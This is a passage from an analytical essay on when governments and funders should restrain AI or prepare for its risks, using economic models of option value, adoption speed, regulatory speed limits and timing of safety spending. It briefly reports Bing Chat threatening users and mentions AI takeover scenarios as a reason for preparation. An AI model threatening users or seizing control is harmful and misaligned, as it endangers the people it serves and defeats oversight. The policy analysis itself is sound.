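| Yes | Yes | 6 if π is below 0.06, 12 if π is above 0.12, and 100π in between | Neither | Either |

In the top row, a chooser who has not acted will later face a loss of 12 or an expected loss of 100π, whichever is smaller. Acting beforehand avoids that loss. Evidence makes it less likely that they will need to take the loss of 12, so it favours waiting.

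In the middle row, precaution works only if taken early, and the prospect of evidence favours taking it, because restraint keeps the government safe while it learns. Suppose a restraint costs 22, of which the government can recover 6 by lifting it later. If the government expects no evidence, the restraint is not worth imposing, because it prevents an expected loss of only 20. If the government expects perfect evidence, it will lift the restraint in the four cases out of five in which the risk is unreal. The average cost then falls to 22 − 0.8 × 6 = 17.2, which is less than 20, so the government should impose the restraint.

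AI policy probably resembles the bottom row, in which late action may still work and early action is partly reversible. In that case, whether to act now or wait depends on current beliefs about the risk and how much new evidence might change them. The general prospect of future research isn't enough to decide.

### Risk aversion and prudence

The chooser in these examples cares only about average costs. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) considers a chooser who also dislikes risk. In its model, society consumes a good that may cause damage in the future, and scientific progress will reveal more about how severe the damage is. The paper examines whether society should cut its consumption earlier because it expects this progress.

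The answer depends on two features of the utility function u(c), which measures how much people value a level of consumption c. Absolute risk aversion, A = −u″/u′, measures how much they would pay to avoid a small gamble. Prudence, P = −u‴/u″, measures how much an uncertain future makes them save. Gollier and colleagues show that scientific progress calls for earlier prevention only if

P > 2A.

In this setting, better information has two opposing effects on how much society sacrifices today. Society can adapt its later consumption to what it learns, so it expects to be better off and has less need to sacrifice now. But its later consumption then depends on the news, which makes the future more variable, and prudent people set more aside for a variable future. The second effect is larger only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion.

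With the utility function economists use most often, in which relative risk aversion is a constant γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, so the condition becomes γ < 1. The prospect of better science is therefore a reason for more prevention now if γ is 0.5, and for less if γ is 2. Economists commonly assume that γ is 1 or more, in which case the prospect of better science is not a reason for more prevention now.

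This result applies to damage that grows with consumption and that society can respond to gradually. It leaves out a sudden catastrophe that closes off all later choices, which is the main worry about AI. In the two-date example, h would usually matter much more than the exact strength of prudence.

This relates to the precautionary principle, which appears in international treaties and some countries' laws. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich describe it as the principle that the prospect of scientific progress should not justify delaying preventive measures. They think three effects may be consistent with it: irreversibility, the precautionary effect just described, and people's aversion to unknown probabilities. None of these supports the principle unconditionally. In the top row of the table above, for instance, the prospect of scientific progress does justify delay.

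### Learning while the technology waits

Epstein's theorem and the model of Gollier and colleagues both assume that evidence arrives regardless of what the decision-maker does. So does *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), which presents the best-known economic model of how fast society should adopt AI. In this model, waiting means delaying the adoption of AI rather than delaying restrictions on it.

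The model's economy has many sectors, each of which uses an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to be harmful. If it is, a disaster arrives at an unknown date, with a constant hazard rate λ. From then on, every sector using the new technology suffers damage proportional to that technology's productivity. With probability η, a sector that has already adopted the new technology cannot switch back to the old one.

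Society learns about a technology's risk from each year without a disaster. If p is the current probability that the technology is harmful, and λ is the rate at which a harmful technology causes a disaster, then p falls at the rate λp(1 − p) until a disaster happens. With Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative numbers, p starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, so p falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

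A social planner should then adopt the new technology in a given sector when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. Write N and O for what the sector produces with the new and old technologies, G and g for their growth rates, ρ for the discount rate, and d for the damage as a multiple of N. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the rule is

N − O > pλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − G)].

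The left side is the extra output from using the new technology today. On the right, pλ is the current chance per year of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck. The bracketed term is what a stuck sector loses forever, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

Under this rule, adoption should be gradual. Sectors with small potential damage meet the condition early, while more dangerous sectors should wait until p has fallen further. The reason to wait is that some sectors may be unable to switch back. If all of them could, η would be zero, and the planner should adopt the technology wherever it was more productive.

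Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. They compare a new technology that grows at 2.6 percent a year with one that grows at 3.8 percent, assuming 2 percent growth for the old technology and a discount rate of 4 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower-growth case and almost 60 in the faster one. Under their formula, the two cases hardly differ after 20 years, when the planner would have adopted the technology in about 3 percent of sectors in the slower-growth case and 5 percent in the faster one. After 40 years, adoption would have reached about 78 percent of sectors in the slower-growth case and 30 percent in the faster one.

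The reason is in the last term of the rule. Permanent damages grow along with the technology, so their present value is proportional to 1/(ρ − G). That factor is about 71 in the slower case and 500 in the faster one. A short delay also sacrifices less when growth is fast, because most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future and remain available afterwards. As the growth rate G approaches the discount rate ρ, optimal adoption falls to zero.

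These numbers depend on the calculation's assumptions, so they are not a timetable for AI. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, and in the slower case it is only 13 percent more productive after 20 years, so the planner gives up little by waiting. A stuck sector also suffers growing damage forever, with no remedy. If people could repair the damage within a decade or two, faster growth would be a much weaker reason for delay. The result also requires the damage to rise in step with productivity. That is plausible for misuse, since a more capable system is more useful to a criminal, but less plausible for harms such as students learning less.

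Private firms would adopt the technology sooner than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxing each sector's use at its own rate could correct this. If the government doesn't know enough to set all those rates, it can instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date.

### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society would learn just as quickly if nobody used the new technology. They justify this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters.

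In his two-period model, society chooses what share x of AI to adopt in the first period. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is greater than b. The key assumption is that if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period is x, so it rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

Suppose that society can withdraw AI in the second period if it proves harmful. With p as the initial probability of harm and β as the discount factor, full adoption in the first period is worth

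b − pd + β(1 − p)b.

The first two terms are the average result in the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing in the second period if AI has proved safe. With invented values of b = 1, d = 5 and β = 0.9, a society that can learn from using AI should adopt it if p is below about 0.32, compared with 0.2 if it expected to learn nothing. At p = 0.3, for example, society expects to lose 0.5 in the first period but to gain 0.63 in the second, because it will continue only if AI is safe. (The formula for the higher cut-off in Gans's 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where his own proof gives a plus.)

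If adoption is irreversible, the experiment does more damage, because whatever society adopts in the first period keeps causing harm in the second. The table gives the best level of first-period adoption for the same numbers. It also includes what Gans calls "lab learning", in which research reveals a real harm with a fixed probability, here 0.6, regardless of how widely people use AI.

| Initial probability of harm | No learning | By doing, reversible | By doing, irreversible | In the lab, reversible | In the lab, irreversible |
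|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | All | All | 73% | All | None |
| 0.21 | None | All | 47% | None | None |
| 0.30 | None | All | None | None | None |

At a probability of 0.15, an optimist who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere should hold back if adoption is irreversible, whether society learns from the lab or from use. Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman on this, but their assumptions lead to different advice for a mild pessimist, at 0.21. If evidence comes from the lab, the pessimist should adopt nothing and wait for the results. If evidence comes only from use, society learns nothing by waiting, so the pessimist should adopt some AI even if adoption is irreversible, and adopt it everywhere if adoption is reversible.

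The disagreement about whether to hurry is partly a factual one about where evidence comes from. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way in the lab and in the world, as many drugs and building materials do, but less well for products that change how people behave. For example, generative AI may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but it may also teach them in new ways, and a short trial would probably show only the first effect.

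Reversibility and scale also limit how far Gans's argument applies. He is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society has experienced before and can respond to. In his reversible case, the worst outcome is one period of damage, after which society withdraws the technology. If the first clear sign of danger is itself the catastrophe, society can't use what it has learned. Using the technology can still provide a warning if smaller failures come first, but the model must then also include the probability that they do.

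Gans also considers investments in preparation, such as better cybersecurity, that would make AI's harms less severe. In his reversible case, they reduce the extra incentive to adopt AI early to learn how bad those harms could be, because the knowledge would prevent less damage.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Real regulators learn both as a technology scales up and as time passes, and they usually know less than the companies they regulate. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines these features in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology at each date and cannot scale back down. The effects of scale and time on learning can interact, since some side effects may appear only at a large scale and only after several years.

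The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because others would bear part of the harm or because the firm would capture an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm has learned or how much risk it is willing to take.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses only its own information to work out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the firm to go further. Below that cap, the firm pays nothing and is free to choose. The cap rises if the evidence is reassuring and stays where it is if the evidence is bad.

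In Gans's example, with a 0.21 probability of harm and irreversible adoption, the cap would be 47 percent in the first period. It would rise to 100 percent in the second period unless signs of harm had appeared, in which case it would stay at 47 percent. A firm that bore only half the damage would want to adopt fully right away, so the cap would restrict it.

Their first theorem is that the adaptive limit gives society the best possible guarantee. No tax, fixed cap or other rule in the model has a better worst case across all the ways the firm might learn and how keen it might be to expand. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof is to show that the limit never does worse than that plan. If the firm expands more slowly than the limit allows, it must have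 a good reason, such as private evidence of danger or the prospect of learning more soon, because it is keener on expansion than society is. Society benefits from the firm's caution at least as much as the firm does, so the regulator has no need to speed it up.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to its own policy. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule among those with the best worst-case guarantee. Time-consistent means that the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would be at least as good for society whatever the firm knows and wants, and better in some cases. This matters because governments often can't bind their successors, and a policy that the next government would have good reason to abandon does little to influence companies today.

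In both theorems, "best" means best in the worst case. A regulator with a good idea of what a firm knows might do better on average with another rule. Both theorems assume that the technology is either good or bad, and that there is only one firm, so no rival can overtake it while it obeys the limit. They also assume that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and fully enforce the cap. The firm must be at least as willing to take risks as society. If fear of lawsuits made it more cautious than society would like, a cap would not speed it up.

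The model also gives no number for the limit. The regulator still has to estimate the probability of harm, the benefits and how quickly evidence will arrive, and disagreements about those estimates remain. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level of the limit, and who should set it, to democratic debate. Writing in June 2026, before that summer's AI incidents, they thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them.

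Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a dangerous technology can become safe over time, as researchers find remedies and governments build institutions. If remedies are harder to find at larger scales, delay helps to reduce the danger as well as reveal it. The same kind of speed limit is still optimal, but the regulator's plan changes to account for this possibility.

### Evidence before policy

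Governments deciding whether to restrain AI face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work. If they postpone restrictions until the data are conclusive, while AI development continues, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the dilemma, which adds that sudden leaps in AI capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk. In the two-date example, the risk of acting too early is represented by the unrecoverable cost of a needless precaution, and the risk of waiting by the probability h.

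Some people think evidence of AI risks should come before policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises this position but quotes several of its defenders. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue highly committal policies, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz thinks governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton point out that there are no past data for checking estimates of the risk from very advanced AI.

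Option value theory supports requiring a high standard of proof before adopting a rule when the rule is hard to undo and the evidence will arrive in time. In Gans's model, early restrictions on use may also prevent people from discovering which harms are real. But a high standard of proof is reasonable only to the extent that mistaken action is worse than mistaken inaction. In the two-date example, the break-even probability of harm for acting now rather than never was 12 percent, which is far short of proof. The lack of past data makes the actual probability harder to estimate, but doesn't mean it is zero.

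Casper and colleagues object that waiting can prevent the evidence from being gathered. Companies decide what to disclose about their own systems. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have legal reasons not to write down the dangers they notice, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Waiting will therefore not reveal such evidence unless someone is required to record it.

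They also think that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every year without a disaster is a reason for more confidence. Casper and colleagues' example shows that this inference is weak when conditions may change. Years of safe use of one generation of AI models are therefore only limited evidence about the safety of a much more capable generation.

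Their proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to start process regulation. They list 15 measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one measure fully in place in February 2025, a government institute for AI. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law, but most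 practices remained voluntary.

In the two-date example, if reporting rules raised the accuracy of the later test from 80 to 90 percent, the cost of waiting would fall from 12.06 to 9.87. Waiting would then cost 2.13 less than acting now, so society should be willing to pay up to 2.13 for the rules. The right decision about the precaution would also change from acting now to waiting. People who oppose early restraint therefore have their own reason to support disclosure laws, because better evidence makes it safer to wait.

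Casper and colleagues may be too quick to treat process rules as nearly free. They say that these rules are usually much less burdensome than substantive ones and that large developers have already promised to do much of what they require. This is reassuring about large developers, but less so about smaller ones. Companies may also respond with long reports that reveal little, so Casper and colleagues want outside assessors and courts to examine the documents, and that review adds to the expense.

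They also note that five of the seventeen researchers had industry affiliations that their article did not disclose, and they compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaigns of delay. The undisclosed affiliations are a good reason to check the researchers' claims carefully, but they do not show that the claims are wrong. Either side can exploit missing evidence. Gollier and Treich warn that interested parties may use a lack of evidence to promote their own interests, and that the precautionary principle can itself be misused for demagogy or protectionism.

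In practice, the two camps agree on much. The seventeen researchers also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do to bring them about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* responds to the evidence dilemma by exploring public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful events. The two camps still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts AI development itself.

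Even good evidence may come too late to be useful. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time, even as knowledge improves. They compare this to a pandemic, where closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when little is known about it, and may achieve nothing once the danger is well understood. If the same is true of AI, a government that waits for evidence might correctly conclude, once it has the evidence, that restraint is no longer worthwhile, but this would not show that it was right to wait.

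Kolt and colleagues recommend rules that can change as governments learn. They note that several frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, allow for revision but don't specify what information would prompt it. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. But a government that postpones restraint could at least name a few findings that would change its decision, such as independent testers confirming a specified dangerous ability, and say how quickly it could act.

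## Preparing for a risk whose date is unknown

How quickly a government can act on new evidence depends partly on what it has already prepared. Waiting here means putting off preparation while AI development continues. A legislature can ban something in a few weeks if it has to, but training inspectors or founding a research field takes longer.

### Lead time

A preparation's lead time is the time from starting it to having it ready. Suppose a government needs five years to build a secure testing laboratory and train its staff, and dangerous AI has a constant arrival hazard of 10 percent a year. If the government starts now, the chance that the AI arrives before the laboratory is ready is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. If it starts in two years, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50 percent.

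At this hazard rate, the average wait for the AI is ten years. If the government knew the AI would arrive in exactly ten years, it could put off the laboratory for five years and lose nothing. Because it doesn't know the date, every month of delay raises the chance that it will be unready.

In general, with a lead time of T years and an arrival hazard of λ a year, a delay of d years raises the chance of being unready by

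e^(−λT) × (1 − e^(−λd)).

The first factor is the chance that a preparation started now would be finished in time. The second is the chance that the AI arrives within a period as long as the delay. For a five-year preparation, a two-year delay does the most harm at a hazard of about 17 percent a year, where it adds 12 percentage points to the chance of being late. At 60 percent a year it adds only 3 or 4 points, because the laboratory would almost certainly be late even without the delay. In that case the government should look for something it can finish sooner. At the same hazard, a two-year delay to a one-year preparation would add 38 points.

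Lead time also weakens the case for waiting in the two-date example. A government that learns the risk is real still has to build its defences, and the time this takes raises h, the chance that a real harm becomes unavoidable in the meantime.

### What to do early and what to leave for later

Work that starts early may be badly aimed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord weighs this drawback, which he calls nearsightedness, against the benefits of starting early. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find out afterwards that policy work would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem without them.

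Other work gains from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it in the first year saves more effort than correcting it in the tenth. People who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought an early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours of later work. By comparison, an hour's wages invested in the stock market would buy only about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Some research also has many stages that must be done in order, so extra staff can't work on them all at once. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the examples he knew from business suggested a time scale of a couple of years at most.

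He thought research on specific risks done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended putting more effort into capacity and direction over the next decade, and more into research on specific risks in the decades after that. He allowed for exceptions: for example, some early research is necessary to find out whether a risk is credible, and a movement without concrete results is hard to keep going.

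This advice relied on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts that Ord cites, the median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he estimated that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for building capacity is now over. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. With those dates, his 2014 argument leaves much less time for recruiting before the direct work has to start.

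Ord still defends some slow projects. A book needs about five years to have an effect, so on his forecast it has an 80 percent chance of being in time and keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for the possibility that the risk might arrive early.

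### Why an early date deserves extra weight

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do some direct work soon. Only the people working now can help if AI arrives early, whereas many people will have had time to work on its safety if it arrives late.

The argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem will take ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand. Each doubling of the total effort then adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it, so the chance rises with the logarithm of the effort. An extra year of work therefore raises the chance less when more work has already been done.

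A small example shows the consequence. AI will arrive either in five years, with probability q = 0.2, or in twenty-five. A team has 100 units of effort to divide between the next five years and the twenty after that. If AI arrives late, each unit of early work will be worth only k = 0.5 of a unit of later work, because it was less well aimed. If the team spends x units early, it should choose x to maximise

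q ln(x) + (1 − q) ln(kx + 100 − x).

The best choice is x = 100q/(1 − k), which is 40. The early date has a 20 percent chance but gets 40 percent of the effort. Raising early effort from 20 to 40 units doubles what is ready at the early date, while the effective total at the late date falls only from 90 to 80. Without diminishing returns, the team should leave everything for later, because a unit of early work would be worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 on average and a unit of later work 0.8. (The logarithm is an approximation, and it fails when effort is close to zero.)

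The team's best early share grows if other people will join in. If outsiders will add another 100 units before the late date, that share rises to 80 units, because the late problem will get plenty of work without the team.

Cotton-Barratt compares work that helps only if AI comes soon, which he defined as within twenty years, with work that helps only if it comes in the fifty years after that. His formula is

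value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = (p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S).

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how well people can aim their work at it today, and r is the total work it will receive before the AI arrives. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

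Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption about other people, that work done today attracts more work and the field keeps growing exponentially. The last two ratios then drop out, and the result depends instead on how much work each problem has received so far. By the median estimate, the early problem had received a third as much as the later one, so the result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later scenario. The inputs were also very uncertain. Multiplying everyone's lowest figures in the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. He claimed only weak support for more work on early arrival, but concluded more firmly that neither scenario is so much more important that people should ignore the other.

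His formula treats success as equally valuable at either date, but Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent better if AI research became fully automated around 2035 instead of 2027. This is mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. If success at the late date is worth 40 percent more in the example above, the best early share falls from 40 percent to 30, which is still more than the share based on probability alone.

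Forethought also finds that the best dates to prepare for depend on what someone has to offer. Researchers who can start at once probably do the most to prevent a takeover by preparing for early dates, because skilled people would be scarce then. Funders may do more by preparing for somewhat later dates, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year.

### A model of when to spend

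Funders also have to decide how fast to spend, since money that stays invested can grow. Cook and Corlouer (2022) model this decision in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. In the model, a single funder controls all the money that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder divides this money between safety research, influence over AI developers, and saving.

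The funder chooses a schedule to maximise

∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−0.02t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and Q(t) is the chance that it then goes well. Q rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate. The last factor discounts later success by 2 percent a year, mostly because some other catastrophe might come first.

Cook supplied the inputs. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20 percent a year at first and by 8.5 percent eventually. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence fades with a half-life of under three years. The table gives the best average annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as an approximate percentage of the funder's capital.

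| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| 10% (medium) | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| 4% (hard) | 35 | 8 | 5 to 6.5 |

By their estimate, the movement was spending at most 3 percent a year, so every entry in the table is a recommendation to spend faster. The bottom row varies most because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AGI is decades away, a little money spent now achieves almost nothing, so the funder should save until it can spend enough to make a difference, but it has no time to do that if AGI is close.

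The higher figures are less well supported once the inputs are treated as uncertain. When Cook replaced his single guesses with ranges, the best simple policy was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and about 6 percent afterwards. In the simpler model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5 percent, even if AGI is likely to come soon.

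These are rough estimates from October 2022. Cook admits he spent only five minutes thinking about some of the inputs. More than half of the wealth he used to calculate the $4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The model also leaves out research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far off.

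A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2 percent discount rate much too high, and a lower rate would favour slower spending. The reader was also puzzled that, in a second version of the model, the funder's effort peaks after the most likely date for AGI to arrive. This happens because the funder's resources grow by 20 to 40 percent a year in that version, faster than the chance of arrival falls after its peak. A funder who doubts that its resources will grow so fast has reason to spend them sooner.

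### Work on systems that do not exist yet

A common objection is that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works, so most early research will be wasted. We can test how much this matters using the example with two arrival dates. If early work is worth only a tenth as much as later work when AI arrives late, as Ord suggested in 2014, k is 0.1 and the best early share falls from 40 percent to 22. If early work is worth nothing by then, the best early share is still 20 percent, which is half the original share and equal to the probability of early arrival.

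The objection eliminates it only if early work is useless even when AI arrives early, which is harder to believe. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, it will probably resemble the systems companies already sell, and researchers can experiment on those today. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues mostly thought that people could aim their work better at the early scenario, which is why the median for that ratio was 1.5. The objection is strongest against detailed technical work meant for systems decades away.

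Cook guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. At a steady rate, that is a loss of about 4 to 15 percent a year, which would leave 44 to 81 percent of the value after five years. Money, trained people and political influence should last longer because they are useful against many versions of the danger, which is why Ord recommended building them up first.

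Cook and Corlouer also considered a funder that gets a clear warning that AGI is near. If the warning comes six months ahead and lets the funder spend a tenth of its money, the funder does 36 percent better than with no warning. But Cook assumed that doubling last-minute spending would produce only about 3.5 percent more research. The possibility of a warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, probably because Cook assumed that research and influence the funder already has make its last-minute spending more productive. A government would probably be in a similar position, since emergency money is of little use without experts to spend it on.

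Early preparation will often look foolish afterwards. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a 1 percent chance that AI comes soon. In most of the other 99 percent of cases, people will look back and think the chance was practically zero. He expects this to discourage researchers from spending twenty years on such a scenario, even when the work is worthwhile.

### What the current forecasts imply

Forecasters still disagree about the date by a decade or more, and the earliest forecasts have recently moved earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They were responding to an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI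 systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given this milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

The group's August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mainly concerned an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of reaching it by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The AI Futures Project's model had produced 70 and nearly 90 percent for those dates, which he thought was too confident.

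The table applies these forecasts, and Ord's, to the laboratory that takes five years to build. Each row assumes the government starts on the date of the forecast or two years later. I interpolated linearly between the published figures.

| Forecast | Unready if it starts at once | Unready if it starts two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 10% a year | 39% | 50% |
| Ord, March 2026 | 20% | about 28% |
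| Halstead, August 2026 | about 66% | about 74% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | more than 50% by the end of 2027 | more than 50% by the end of 2027 |

The milestones differ from row to row, so part of the gap between the rows isn't due to disagreement. None of the milestones is itself a catastrophe, and a given defence might be needed before or after any of them.

On Ord's forecast, the laboratory will probably be ready in time, and a two-year delay adds about 8 points to the chance that it isn't. On the November forecast, it will probably be late with or without the delay. Even odds by the end of 2027 correspond to a constant hazard of about 60 percent a year. At that rate, the government should focus on preparations it can finish in months, because one that takes a year would have a 46 percent chance of being late if started now and a 60 percent chance if started six months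 from now. On Ord's forecast, the same six-month delay would add only about 2 points.

The forecasts also affect how much work the team should do early. The 20 percent chance of early arrival in the earlier example is Ord's figure for the next five years, and it implied spending 40 percent of the effort in that time. If the chance is 50 percent or more, and early work keeps half its value, the team should spend all its effort in the first five years. Cook's 2022 table did not include a median as early as 2027.

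Other observers doubt the November forecast. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have relied too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter pieces of real research than the forecasts implied, and he finds the gap is growing. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that progress has sped up but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

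Waiting for forecasters to settle their disagreement is risky, because forecasts can change faster than a government can prepare. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the group's model, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. A government that started a five-year programme only when the forecasts became alarming would have little chance of finishing it in time. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude responses will still be possible.

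He recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, and he thinks governments and universities do too little of it. But he worries that many specialists who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival and neglecting work that takes five years or more, such as training students and founding new fields of research.

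## Losses of unknown and extreme size

The size of a possible AI catastrophe is even harder to forecast than its date. Some possible losses, such as human extinction, are so large that even a remote chance of them could dominate the calculation.

Suppose the loss in the two-date example is 10,000 instead of 100. A probability of 0.2 percent then gives the same expected loss as before, 20, and justifies a precaution costing 12 if the choice is now or never. The break-even probability falls from 12 percent to 0.12 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. The estimates range from below 0.01 percent (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance at 0.38 percent. Of these three estimates,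 only LeCun's is too low to justify the precaution.

The timing is a separate matter. Waiting here means postponing the precaution while AI development continues. If the chooser will learn whether the risk is real, and h is again the chance that a real harm becomes unavoidable in the meantime, the expected cost of waiting is

0.002 × [10,000h + 12(1 − h)] = 0.024 + 19.976h.

This exceeds 12 only if h is above 0.60, close to the original 0.55. A loss a hundred times larger and a hundred times less likely therefore hardly changes the decision about when to act. If the loss is a hundred times larger but its probability stays at 20 percent, the break-even h falls to about 0.005, so acting now is almost always better.

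Even then, the chooser has to know which precaution to take. Suppose there are two, each costing 12, and only one would work. The chooser can't take both, just as advanced AI research can't be both concentrated in one government project and spread among many. The chooser doesn't know today which one works but will know by the second date. If the probability of the loss is 20 percent and its size is 10,000, picking one now has an expected cost of 12 plus half of 2,000, or 1,012. If h is 0.1, waiting has an expected cost of about 212. With a loss of 100, picking now costs 22 and waiting costs about 14. The larger loss therefore raises the advantage of waiting from about 8 to about 800.

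In general, let w be the chance that a precaution chosen today would work, and w′ the chance that one chosen later would, if it is not too late. When the loss is very large, the cost of the precaution hardly matters, and waiting is better if

(1 − h)w′ > w.

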